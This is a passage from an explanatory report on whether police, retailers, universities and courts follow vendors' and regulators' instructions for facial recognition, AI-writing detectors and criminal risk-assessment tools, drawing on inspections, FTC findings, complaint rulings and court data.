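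The department also limits which photographs its officers may search. NYPD's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), describes comparing a suspect's image with a gallery of arrest and parole photographs. In an August letter, the Legal Aid Society (2025) quotes an earlier version, which prohibits comparisons with images outside the department's own collection unless one of three senior officials approves the search in a specific case for a stated reason. If an official approves a kind of use that the policy doesn't cover, the department must publish an addendum.

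The letter alleges that officers went beyond these limits in some cases. The policy's list of changes is only a partial check on this allegation, because it doesn't show whether officers ran searches without seeking approval. It includes two addenda from late 2023, one a general update with minor edits and the other a revision of the section on disparate impacts. The only later entry is a February 2026 revision to comply with a new city law. So either officials approved no new kind of search after 2023, or the department did not publish the addendum that its policy requires.

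Legal Aid asked the city's inspector general for the NYPD to investigate, and the inspector general's office published its report on 17 November 2026. According to The Chief, the office found that the department largely complies with the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act, a 2020 city law, but has gaps in its training, oversight and record keeping for face recognition.

These two findings are compatible because the law requires the department to publish policies on how it uses surveillance tools, and detectives may not follow a published policy. The second finding bears more directly on what officers do. Gaps in training and records make departures from policy likely and hard to detect, but they don't show how many occurred. The NYPD said it was reviewing the report. Legal Aid said the findings confirmed its concerns.

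### The British inspection

A problem with the software prompted the British inspection. In December 2025 the Home Office published test results for the algorithm that searches the Police National Database. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* quotes the finding that, in limited circumstances, the algorithm was more likely to "incorrectly include some demographic groups in its search results".

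The software was more likely to suggest the wrong person from some groups. The official response was that investigators would catch these errors because they knew that a match was only intelligence. The *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* stated that the police were confident that "established training, processes and operational practices protect the public" from this bias. The police and government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to examine how these safeguards worked in practice.

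The inspectorate published its report in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, quotes the main finding that some investigators using retrospective facial recognition (RFR) "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" and that they had to make further inquiries before taking action. Others did not always do enough to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action.

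The first of these findings weakens the official defence most, because an investigator who has never learned the rule can't provide the protection that the police said their training ensured. The remedy also differs from the one needed in Florence, where the prosecutor trusted officers to use their judgment. Training may help people who don't know the rule, but it will do less for those who think looking at two photographs satisfies it.

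Inspectors also found that users had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces, which made the results less reliable. This is the same kind of departure as in St. Louis. It also weakens the later check, because an investigator has less detail to go on when comparing a blurred face with a clear custody photograph. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. By the formula given earlier, a larger gallery can produce more false matches, and some of these would be of people whose photographs should have been deleted.

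The inspectorate's evidence has one important advantage over a list of wrongful arrests, which is that inspectors looked at how forces normally use the software rather than starting from cases that had gone wrong. But the published findings use words like "some" and "a small number" and don't give a rate. According to inspectorate figures reported in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. Somebody therefore had to decide how to handle possible matches from about 215,600 searches. If investigators mishandled even 1 per cent of those, there would be more than 2,000 cases a year.

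Scottish figures suggest that reviewers reject most of the possible matches that facial recognition software returns. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025) covers 4,006 searches by Police Scotland in 2023–24, of which 3,813 used the Police National Database. About 2 per cent gave a positive match. That figure probably excludes possible matches that the software returned and a person then rejected. If so, reviewers rejected nearly everything they saw, which is consistent with their instructions. The review also found that Police Scotland had no specific policy for these searches, so its staff had no detailed internal rules to follow.

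CaraComp reports that the police don't always log their use of facial recognition software. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told the Guardian that people could therefore become suspects without knowing why. Inspectors are also unlikely to find unlogged searches, so the inspection may have missed some of the worst practice.

Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, welcomed the report's recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities" and said the police remained committed to responsible use. Pete Fussey, a criminologist at the University of Southampton who used to advise the police, was less satisfied. He pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny of AI systems, but the report gives examples of investigators who accepted the computer's suggestions without question.

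### Data protection audits

In August 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reported on audits of five police forces. According to Infosecurity Magazine, compliance was inconsistent, and it was higher for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches. Live systems compare the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The ICO asked for improvements in senior oversight, training, record keeping and checks on accuracy and bias. It also asked forces to make sure that images for retrospective searches came from appropriate sources. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* adds that the regulator was concerned about whether staff understood their roles.

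Some forces evidently have good procedures even for retrospective searches, which others handle badly. The ICO's *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* (2025) gives the two Welsh forces its "high" rating for retrospective use and finds only limited scope for improvement. South Wales has experience with these searches, having run 1,727 on the national database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, though the Metropolitan Police ran far more (31,078).

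The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audits police forces' compliance with data protection law. It looks at whether a force has a lawful basis for its searches, keeps proper records and deletes images on time. These safeguards help, but a detective could still make an unjustified arrest after a properly documented search, so a good rating doesn't establish that detectives treat matches as leads. The ICO also warns that its ratings may not be a comprehensive assessment because of the audit method it used.

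Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that an ICO audit found a "reasonable" level of assurance for Essex Police's live facial recognition system. The force had paused its deployments before the audit, so the auditors could examine policies, records and past decisions but could not watch officers respond to alerts. The ICO also told Leicestershire Police to document its searches of the national database.

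There are plausible reasons to expect better compliance in live use than in retrospective searches. A live deployment has a start and an end, a small team runs it, and a senior officer can be held responsible for it. The results of a retrospective search may go to any investigator in the force, who may see only a few a year. An officer who receives a live alert can speak to the person immediately and look at an identity document. By contrast, Shute searched for Gatlin's face months after the assault, when even an innocent man would struggle to remember where he had been. The auditors have not published any findings that test these explanations.

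### Live face recognition logs

Live systems also leave better public records. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a log on the UK government's website, lists deployments at Holyhead, a ferry port in Wales. From 10 to 12 November, one camera covered ten sailings and detected 2,038 faces, which the system checked against a watchlist of 1,942 people. The threshold was 0.64. On 27 November, two cameras ran for 48 minutes at the same threshold, with a watchlist of 4,867 people. The system raised no alerts on either occasion.

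Anyone can read the threshold from this log, whereas the public could learn the threshold used by Rekognition's police customers only if they volunteered it, as Washington County did. Two deployments are a very small sample, but the entries are good evidence that the operators used one setting consistently. The software applied the setting, so operators did not have to remember it for each face. The log gives no evidence about whether operators followed the rule that a match is only a lead, because there were no alerts to act on.

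POST reports that the live systems used by London's Metropolitan Police produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 at a threshold of 0.6, of which 2,067 were correct. An officer who trusted every alert would have had the wrong person only ten times. Police made 962 arrests, so more than half of the correct alerts did not lead to one, although some people may be on a watchlist for reasons other than arrest.

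This record of accuracy weakens one reason for the rule about leads, because an unchecked alert is much less dangerous than an unchecked result from a blurred photograph, where the right person may not be in the gallery at all. But it also gives officers less practice at finding the system wrong, and experiments on human face checking, discussed later, suggest that people are not very good at noticing such errors. The Holyhead log records alerts, incorrect alerts and arrests, but not what else the officers knew about a person before arresting them.

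## What regulators and complaint bodies found in shops and universities

From 2012 to 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used live facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, mostly in shops in large cities. The Metropolitan Police's live alerts were nearly always correct, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Rite Aid's software raised thousands of false ones (FTC, 2023). Rite Aid settled the FTC's federal court complaint without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has tested them. They still deserve close attention because the FTC drew on Rite Aid's internal presentations, messages to vendors and alert logs.

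### The photographs on Rite Aid's watchlist

Rite Aid bought its software from one vendor and later switched to another, neither of which the FTC names. Shop staff added photographs to a watchlist of people they suspected, which Rite Aid called enrolling them. The list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. When the software scored a customer's face above a set threshold for similarity to someone on the list, it sent an alert to an employee's phone with both pictures and an instruction. The most common instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Rite Aid told employees to act only if they believed the match was right.

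The first vendor told Rite Aid that photo quality was extremely important and that "without good quality photos, an enrollment is not useful." Rite Aid's own rules required even lighting on the face, both ears equally visible, a neutral expression and no glasses.

Staff regularly enrolled photographs that broke these rules, including stills from security cameras, phone photos, and pictures of driving licences and video monitors. Some faces were blurred, badly lit, turned away from the camera or partly hidden by a hat. One employee told a vendor that most of the images from the facial recognition cameras were inadequate, because the cameras didn't adjust to changes in daylight and many of the incidents happened at night.

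Rite Aid's image rules were hard for staff to follow with the equipment they had, because shoplifters don't take off their glasses and face the security camera. The company also trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", which an employee with only a blurred still of a thief could not do while following the image rules.

This is the clearest example in the complaint of Rite Aid going against a vendor's advice. The advice was about what would work, and the FTC does not quote any minimum standard from the vendor. Staff also broke detailed rules, but those were Rite Aid's own.

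### False alerts across the country

A photograph enrolled in one shop could set off alerts in shops thousands of miles away. A longer watchlist gives each customer more chances of a false match. If the false match rate is 1 in 10 million per comparison, a shop with 1,000 visitors a day and a watchlist of 20,000 people can expect two false alerts a day. With a list of only 500 people enrolled at nearby shops, it could expect one every 20 days.

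Between December 2019 and July 2020, the software raised over 5,000 alerts in shops more than 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. Some of these could have been correct, since a thief may visit shops far apart. But over 2,000 alerts came so soon after a distant alert for the same person that one individual could hardly have caused both.

Poor photographs made things worse, because a single one can resemble many people. One entry set off over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 shops from New York to Seattle. A Rite Aid executive complained to a vendor that another entry, uploaded the same day, had caused "dozens of false alerts". That second entry carried an instruction for staff to contact the police.

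Staff could have removed images that kept producing bad matches if anyone had been tracking the results. A shop in the Bronx enrolled one image in May 2020, and by July it had set off over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5 per cent of the company's total for the period. More than 99 per cent of the image's alerts were in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of them, always "Bad Match".

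Rite Aid chose the threshold in consultation with its vendors, so the FTC doesn't accuse it of ignoring a recommended setting the way Washington County did. But its employees, like the county's deputies, generally couldn't see the scores. The FTC found that low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. It also found that these alerts were significantly more common in shops in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, so staff there had the most to gain from seeing the scores.

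### What employees did with the alerts

Rite Aid's second system let employees record what happened after each alert, and company policy required them to do so. They recorded nothing for about two thirds of the alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. Without those records, Rite Aid could not calculate how often the software was wrong.

Some alerts told staff only to observe the person or offer customer service. Employees responding to these alerts recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing them. The records probably overstate how often employees asked customers to leave, because they may have been more likely to log a confrontation than a few minutes of watching someone. Even so, staff repeatedly went further than their instructions allowed.

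Employees were supposed to call out the name in the watchlist entry before asking anyone to leave. By July 2020 most entries had no name, but employees still recorded thousands of cases in which they asked customers to leave on the basis of a nameless entry. The only remaining check in those cases was the employee's comparison of the two pictures. In one incident the software matched a Black woman to a photograph that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". The employees called the police and asked her to leave before they noticed the mistake.

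Rite Aid required employees who used the system to have one to two hours of training, but in nearly all cases it had no record that the employee had received any. The training materials covered how to navigate the app and enrol people, and mentioned false matches only in passing, if at all. Rite Aid knew from complaints that some employees were using the system without authorisation or training.

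These were mostly breaches of Rite Aid's own policies, though in some areas, such as testing for accuracy, it had no policy. The vendors required very little of Rite Aid. The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. The second vendor's alerts warned that the software had found only a "PROBABLE match" and added, "Discretion is advised." This wording made clear that the match might be wrong, but not what an employee should check. At least one vendor could also have known that staff were ignoring the rules, because the FTC cites data held by Rite Aid and its vendor as evidence of this.

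### The settlement and Rite Aid's reply

The settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops or online for five years. The FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* also requires the company to delete the photographs and any models built from them. Before using another kind of biometric surveillance, the company must assess the risks in writing, and it must repeat the assessment at least once a year. The assessment must cover any accuracy tests and how closely they resembled real conditions. A federal judge approved the settlement in February 2024, and the FTC issued its final order that March.

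Rite Aid said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about facial recognition. It described the system as a pilot in a limited number of shops, which it had ended before the FTC began to investigate. The FTC says the system was used in "hundreds of stores". The two descriptions may differ less than they seem to, because the 130 or so shops that raised alerts for one entry were a majority of those using the system, which puts the total under about 300. But the system ran for eight years, which is long for a pilot. The FTC also alleges that Rite Aid stopped only after learning that the press was about to report on it, which is compatible with the company's account of the timing.

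### Turnitin's instruction to universities

Turnitin, a US company whose software many universities use to check for plagiarism, gives its customers a more definite instruction than Rite Aid's vendors did. In 2023 it added a detector for AI-written text. According to Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report*, the detector can misidentify human writing and "should not be used as the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". Turnitin's *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?* suggests using the score to start a conversation with the student and leaves the decision about misconduct to the instructor.

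Turnitin's score is the percentage of a document's prose that the software identifies as likely to be AI writing. A score of 100 per cent means that it flagged all the prose it could assess, not that it is certain AI wrote the essay. Steptoe's *AI And Plagiarism In Higher Education* (2026), a law firm's guidance for universities, describes a typical detector score as the likelihood that AI wrote a paper, which is wrong for Turnitin.

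Turnitin's own test results show why a university needs evidence beyond the detector's result. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* reports that in 2023 the detector caught 84.2 per cent of AI-written documents and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of human-written ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 essays.

| Essays written by AI | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged essays written by people |
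|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 842 | 63 | about 7% |
| 100 | 84 | 69 | about 45% |

The detector makes mistakes at the same rate in both rows, but in a class where hardly anyone cheats, nearly half of the students it flags are innocent. An instructor can't tell from the score alone which kind of class they have.

Turnitin's instruction doesn't define an adverse action, which might mean only a penalty or might also include opening an investigation. It also doesn't specify how much other evidence a university needs, so a university could comply by adding very weak evidence to the score.

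### Complaints in England and Wales

Students in England and Wales who have exhausted their university's appeals can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). In July 2025 the OIA published six case summaries under the title *AI and academic misconduct*. In four of them, a detector had flagged a student's work.

| Student | Evidence besides the detector | Faults the OIA identified | Result |
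|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic student | The panel's reading of the essay and comparison with earlier work | Earlier work not shared with the student; too few reasons | Justified |
| International student, coursework | An oral examination | No evidence shared beforehand; reliance on the oral examination alone | Justified |
| International student, module assignment | A supposed admission in an oral examination | No such admission in the transcript; no request for drafts | Partly justified |
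| Postgraduate | References that appeared to be invented | No detailed response to the student's explanation | Settled |

The OIA did not find that any university in these cases had relied on the score alone. In the autistic student's case, it was satisfied that the panel had engaged with the essay itself. But the panel had failed to consider the student's planning notes properly, and the university cleared the student when it reconsidered the case.

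The module assignment case comes closest to a breach of Turnitin's instruction. The university claimed that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the OIA read the transcript and found that the student had described using Google to look up synonyms. Without the admission, the university had not shown what evidence supported its finding about AI. That finding may have rested on the Turnitin score, but the OIA did not say so. It did find that the university had failed to ask for notes and earlier drafts, a step in its own procedure. The OIA upheld the complaint only in part because it accepted a separate finding of collusion.

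Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) opens by describing universities that "relied too heavily" on detection software. This fairly describes the OIA's general concern, but most of its findings were narrower and were about sharing evidence and giving reasons. In the postgraduate's case, for example, the university gave significant weight to the apparently fake references, which are good evidence of AI use regardless of the detection score. Its mistake was failing to say why it rejected the student's explanation that they had recorded real sources incorrectly.

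The other two complaints failed. In one, the student had admitted to examiners that they had used AI in their dissertation without declaring it. In the other, an MBA student ran a marker's feedback through a detector and accused the university of using AI to write it. The university replied that detectors do not give conclusive results, and the OIA agreed that the university could give more weight to the marker's own account. It would be inconsistent for a university that takes this position to treat a detector result as conclusive against a student.

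In its *Casework note*, published with the summaries, the OIA reminds universities that they must prove misconduct and that the student doesn't have to disprove it. It expects them to show students any detector report and to weigh it against other evidence. It also asks them to consider whether their assumptions about AI use could be biased against the writing style of disabled students or those writing in a second language.

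### The Adelphi ruling

In January 2026 a New York judge overturned a finding by Adelphi University that a first-year student, Orion Newby, had used AI to write a history essay. Newby's professor, Micah Oelze, had given the essay zero and reported him. Oelze cited a Turnitin score of 100 per cent and claimed that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant. He also wrote that the essay did not sound like Newby or any other college student. Newby denied using AI and, according to Newsday, said the help he had told Oelze about came from a tutor, not Grammarly.

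Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, gave several reasons for her decision. Oelze had emailed Newby after the finding to say he had expected the university to make its own decision. He advised Newby to remind the integrity office that AI had not written the essay. This advice at the very least weakened the charge. Adelphi had also ignored the results of two other detectors, which had both classed the essay as human writing. It had given Newby no chance to consult an adviser, though its code of conduct promised one. The official who had issued the finding also decided the appeal.

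Marber decided that Adelphi had no rational basis for its finding and had broken its own rules. She didn't decide whether Turnitin's detector is accurate or whether Adelphi had followed Turnitin's instructions. Steptoe presents the case as a warning against overreliance on detectors, and contrasts it with *Yang v. Neprash*, in which the University of Minnesota, which had not used a detector, successfully defended its expulsion of a doctoral student. But Minnesota had also given its student detailed notice, an advocate and an appeal, so its better procedure may explain the different result.

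Adelphi probably did not break Turnitin's rule as written. It told the court that Oelze had relied on ten years of experience and the content of the essay as well as the score. But a professor who has just seen a score of 100 per cent is likely to find that an essay sounds artificial, much as a detective is likely to see a resemblance between two photographs that software has already matched. Oelze's opinion would be stronger evidence if he had formed it before he ran the detector, but neither Marber nor Newsday says which came first.

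### Australian Catholic University

The strongest published evidence that a university relied on the score alone comes from journalists. Emails and documents obtained by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, indicated that Australian Catholic University regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone (Bergin, 2025, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*). The ABC also reported that the university recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of which concerned AI.

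A report marked 84 per cent of one paramedic student's essay as AI writing. When the student asked for further evidence, the university sent the same essay without the highlighting. Integrity officers had also asked accused students for their notes and internet search histories, which in practice left the students to prove their innocence.

The university's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated" but gave no others. She told the ABC that the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and had immediately dismissed any case where the Turnitin report was the only evidence.

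Both accounts could be partly true, because staff may have opened many cases on the score alone and the university may have dropped them before imposing a penalty. Broadley's "immediately" is harder to accept, since the students who spoke to the ABC described waiting months for the university to clear them, and the paramedic student's case appears to have rested on the report. A nursing student, Madeleine, waited six months with "results withheld" on her transcript, and believes this kept her from getting a graduate job. If adverse action includes withholding results, a university can depart from Turnitin's instruction without finding anyone guilty.

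The university stopped using the detector in March 2025. According to internal documents, it had known of problems with the tool for more than a year.

### A stricter rule at Melbourne

Some universities have adopted Turnitin's instruction and gone further. At the University of Melbourne, staff need evidence besides a high score even to make an allegation, not only to justify a penalty. This evidence can include invented references, a sharp difference from the student's earlier work or odd file metadata. The university also advises staff to use the detector only on pieces longer than 300 words and to focus on scores of 20 per cent or more. Turnitin has since built similar limits into the product.

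Staff did not always follow this rule. *The Algorithm on Trial*, an investigation by Melbourne's student newspaper, Farrago, quotes the student union's advocacy service as saying that many allegations in the months after the detector arrived in April 2023 were "based solely off" the score. The service sees only students in trouble, but its criticism is more believable because it also says that training and policy changes in 2025 improved matters.

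A tutor told the newspaper that markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, while a proper investigation of whether AI wrote it takes about two hours. Markers therefore have a strong incentive to find a second piece of evidence quickly. In one recent case, the university accused a student on the basis of a score above 50 per cent and inconsistent referencing. The hearing lasted about five minutes, with a single question about why the writing might have been flagged as AI-generated. The university dropped the allegation a week later.

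That allegation satisfied Melbourne's rule because the referencing was a second piece of evidence. The evidence was weak, since plenty of students who don't use AI are careless with references. It is hard to prove that a score was the sole basis for an accusation, because nearly every essay has some other flaw, and a marker can put in the report a flaw they would have ignored if the score had been low.

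### Which cases come to light

Regulators and courts can see evidence that outsiders rarely get. The OIA caught the false admission because it had the full transcript, and Marber had Oelze's email. The FTC's figures on unrecorded outcomes cover all of Rite Aid's alerts over several months, including those nobody complained about. But the FTC wrote its complaint to win a case and chose its examples accordingly. Powers to demand documents also help little when a company hasn't kept them. When the FTC asked Rite Aid in December 2022 how it had vetted its suppliers' data security, the company had no records for many of the suppliers.

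University cases reach an outside body only if a student objects and persists. The OIA receives a "small number of complaints" about AI, though universities tell it that they are handling more such cases internally. It suspects that students with light penalties seldom complain. Few families would or could spend as much as Newby's to contest a finding. His penalty was a plagiarism workshop, but his mother told Newsday that the family had spent a six-figure sum on legal costs, partly because a second finding could have led to expulsion.

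The number of essays that could lead to an accusation is far larger. InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026) reports that, in Turnitin's data for October 2025 to April 2026, 10 per cent of submissions from Australian universities and colleges contained more than 80 per cent AI writing. Nobody has published how instructors handled these submissions. Many instructors may have looked at the score, talked to the student and taken no further action, as Turnitin suggests. Others may have punished students on the score alone, and a student who had used AI would have little reason to complain.

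In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem asserts that scores are "frequently" the sole basis for misconduct proceedings in UK universities. The OIA cases cited don't establish this, and the article offers no other data on it. To test the claim, someone would have to take a random sample of misconduct files from several universities, including those in which the student accepted the penalty, and check what evidence each contained before the student was accused.

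## Court data on risk scores and the recommendations attached to them

American courts are easier to study than universities, which rarely let outsiders see why they accused a student. Court records often contain a risk score, the recommendation that came with it and the judge's decision, for thousands of people at a time. They show that judges frequently reject the recommendations. Most of these rejections are permitted, since tools used before trial leave the decision to the judge. The history of COMPAS provides better evidence of departure from a vendor's instructions. Northpointe built the tool for planning supervision and treatment, but judges have cited it when sending people to prison.

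### From a score to a recommendation

Courts in several states use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, when deciding whether to release someone before trial. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Staff record nine facts about the person, including age, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. They convert these into points on three scales, which estimate the risk of a missed court date, a new arrest and a new arrest for violence. They then convert the points on each scale into a score from 1 to 6, with 6 the highest risk. Finally, they look up the scores for missed court dates and new arrests in a six-by-six table, the release conditions matrix, which gives a level of supervision.

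Each jurisdiction decides what goes in its own table, so two people with identical scores may get different advice in different counties.

New York City has its own tool, the Release Assessment. Staff of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA) interview people in the courthouse cells before their first hearing and give each a score from 0 to 25. A high score means the person is likely to return to court. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) reports that anyone with 19 points or more is recommended for release without bail or supervision. Between 12 and 18 points, the recommendation can depend on the charge, and someone accused of a violent felony needs a higher score than someone accused of a misdemeanour.

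That difference is a policy choice. The designers assumed that judges would want more certainty before releasing a person accused of violence, although people facing such charges are more likely than others to return to court. A judge can accept the tool's prediction about a defendant and still disagree with the cutoff the designers chose.

COMPAS shows its risk scores as bars on a chart, from 1 to 10. Each score ranks a person within a comparison group of other offenders. A score of 4 means that about 60 per cent of the group look riskier than that person and 30 per cent look less risky.

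### COMPAS and the Zilly sentence

Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) says the tool can inform decisions about "placement, supervision and case management". "Placement" could arguably include a judge's choice between prison and probation, but the scores are poorly suited to setting a sentence. The score for violent reoffending leaves out the current offence, because Northpointe found that it did not help predict future violence. It also weighs age heavily. In the guide's own example, a 51-year-old with several arrests for violence, the first at 33, scores only 3. If he were 25 and his first arrest had come at 16, he would score 8. A judge who set sentences by this score would punish the younger man more for the same crime, largely because of his age.

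In February 2013 Paul Zilly came before Judge James Babler in Barron County, Wisconsin, for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that the prosecution and defence had agreed on a plea deal, with the prosecutor recommending a year in county jail followed by supervision. But Northpointe's software had rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime and a medium risk for reoffending in general. Babler called the assessment "about as bad as it could be", rejected the deal and gave him two years in state prison.

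Zilly's public defender appealed and called Tim Brennan, the creator of COMPAS, as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed it for sentencing and had "wanted to stay away from the courts". He said he had gradually softened on its use in court, but disliked the idea of basing a decision on COMPAS alone. Babler then cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given the same sentence without the score.

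Babler estimated that the score had added six months to the sentence. Court records rarely contain such estimates, because judges have no reason to work out what they would have done without one of the documents in front of them. By the same estimate, the score can explain only part of the outcome, since Babler would apparently have exceeded the plea deal without it.

Brennan's testimony is good evidence of what he intended when he designed COMPAS. It is weaker evidence that Babler broke an instruction, because Babler may not have been told what Brennan intended. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections, which had begun using COMPAS statewide in 2012, attached the results to the presentence reports that judges receive, and Babler may never have seen any of Northpointe's guide.

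The company's position on sentencing also changed. COMPAS's creator had not designed it for sentencing, so a judge who used it that way in 2013 was going beyond its intended purpose. In March 2015 Northpointe published a white paper, Brennan and Ilarraza's *Connecting the Dots*, on how risk and needs assessment could support sentencing decisions. After that, judges who used COMPAS at sentencing had the vendor's encouragement, at least for some uses.

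Officials also use tools other than COMPAS outside their original purpose. The campaign group Movement Alliance Project interviewed officials across the country, and its *How Assessments are Used* gives the example of Somerset, Maine. Staff there used the LSI-R, a questionnaire that its developers had not calibrated for pretrial use, to set supervision levels for people awaiting trial.

### The Loomis cautions

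Six months after Zilly's first sentencing, another Wisconsin judge cited COMPAS in sentencing Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed Loomis had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His COMPAS scores were high on all three scales. This time, the presentence report warned against using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) quotes that warning.

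The prosecutor nevertheless told the court that the scores were factors "in determining the appropriate sentence". Judge Scott Horne called Loomis "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. Loomis received six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

The Department of Corrections had written this caution, so if Horne broke a rule, it was the deployer's, not Northpointe's. Like the warning on Robert Williams's match report in Detroit, the caution appeared in the document the decision-maker was using, but neither the prosecutor nor the judge treated it as a reason to leave the score out.

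Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed but limited how judges may use risk scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. A judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

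The court required every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to list these limits, along with five cautions:

- Northpointe treats the method as a trade secret, so nobody outside the company can see how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
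- The comparison group is national, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

Judges would probably struggle to obey these limits reliably. The court allowed them to consider a score when deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. If that person faces prison, deciding that they can't be usually means imprisoning them. The ruling also allows judges to use low scores to divert people from prison, which leaves those with high scores more likely to go there. ProPublica reports that developers originally designed most modern risk tools to show judges what treatment someone might need, but that a person the court finds ineligible for treatment in the community may be locked up instead.

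The court also accepted Horne's statement, made at a later hearing, that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and it concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. That may be true, but a judge who has already passed sentence has an obvious reason to say so, and few people can accurately remember how much one item among many influenced them. Babler's statement is more convincing because it went against his own earlier decision.

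Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the court had failed to protect defendants' rights. equivant, which sells the Northpointe products, welcomed the ruling. Its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* announced that Wisconsin could continue to use COMPAS to help with sentencing, though it quoted the condition that judges observe the cautions.

The facts of the case give some reason to doubt that the cautions changed much. Horne had two of the three limits in writing when he sentenced Loomis, and he cited the score anyway. The longer list might have worked better, since it includes reasons to distrust the score as well as a rule about its use. A good test would compare sentences for people with similar crimes and records but different COMPAS scores, before and after July 2016. If the cautions worked, a high score should have made less difference to the sentence after that date. Counting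 how often judges mention COMPAS would not be enough, because the ruling gave them a reason to stop mentioning it even if they still relied on it.

### Overrides in New York City

Pretrial court data show whether judges follow advice they are free to reject. CJA describes its tool as "one of the factors judges consider" (Fox and Peterson, 2020, *CJA's Updated Release Assessment*), so a judge who considers the recommendation and rejects it is acting within the instructions.

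Goh and colleagues compared the recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. They left out cases that ended at the first hearing and people whom police had released with a ticket, because CJA does not interview them. "Release" in the table means release without bail or supervision.

| Charge | Release recommended | Judge released, all cases | Judge released when recommended | Judge released when the tool advised against it |
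|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% | 83% | 25% |
| Non-violent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% | 11% |
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% | 4% |

In violent felony cases with a recommendation for release, judges set bail or ordered detention 41 per cent of the time and chose supervised release in another 29 per cent. They released people with a perfect score of 25 without conditions in only 39 per cent of these cases.

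The 83 per cent rate of agreement with release recommendations for misdemeanours is not strong evidence that judges used the tool, because they released 78 per cent of everyone charged with a misdemeanour. A judge who released that share without looking at the recommendations would have agreed with about 78 per cent of those for release. Judges released people far more often when the tool recommended release than when it advised against it, but this doesn't prove that they used the tool either, because its recommendations and their decisions both depend on a person's criminal record.

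Goh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether judges read the recommendation. When a decision differs from the recommendation, the judge may have deliberately overridden it or never read it.

They still criticise the judges, partly on legal grounds. Under New York law, judges must choose the conditions needed to ensure that a person returns to court, and they may not set bail because someone seems dangerous. Among people whom the tool recommended for release and judges did release, 90 per cent attended every court date, as did 92 per cent of those charged with violent felonies. On this view, judges are setting bail for thousands of people who would have returned without it.

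The judges have a partial defence, because the same law requires them to consider some factors that the tool leaves out. Since 2022 the law's list of factors has included any history of using or possessing a firearm. Judges followed only 11 per cent of recommendations for release in violent felony cases involving firearms or other weapons, compared with 48 per cent in assault cases. The list may explain some of that gap. But an earlier study by the same research group found that people charged with felony weapons offences were more likely than others to return to court, so the gap is hard to justify as a way to prevent missed court dates. If judges were worried about public safety, they were departing from state law, which is more serious than disagreeing with the tool.

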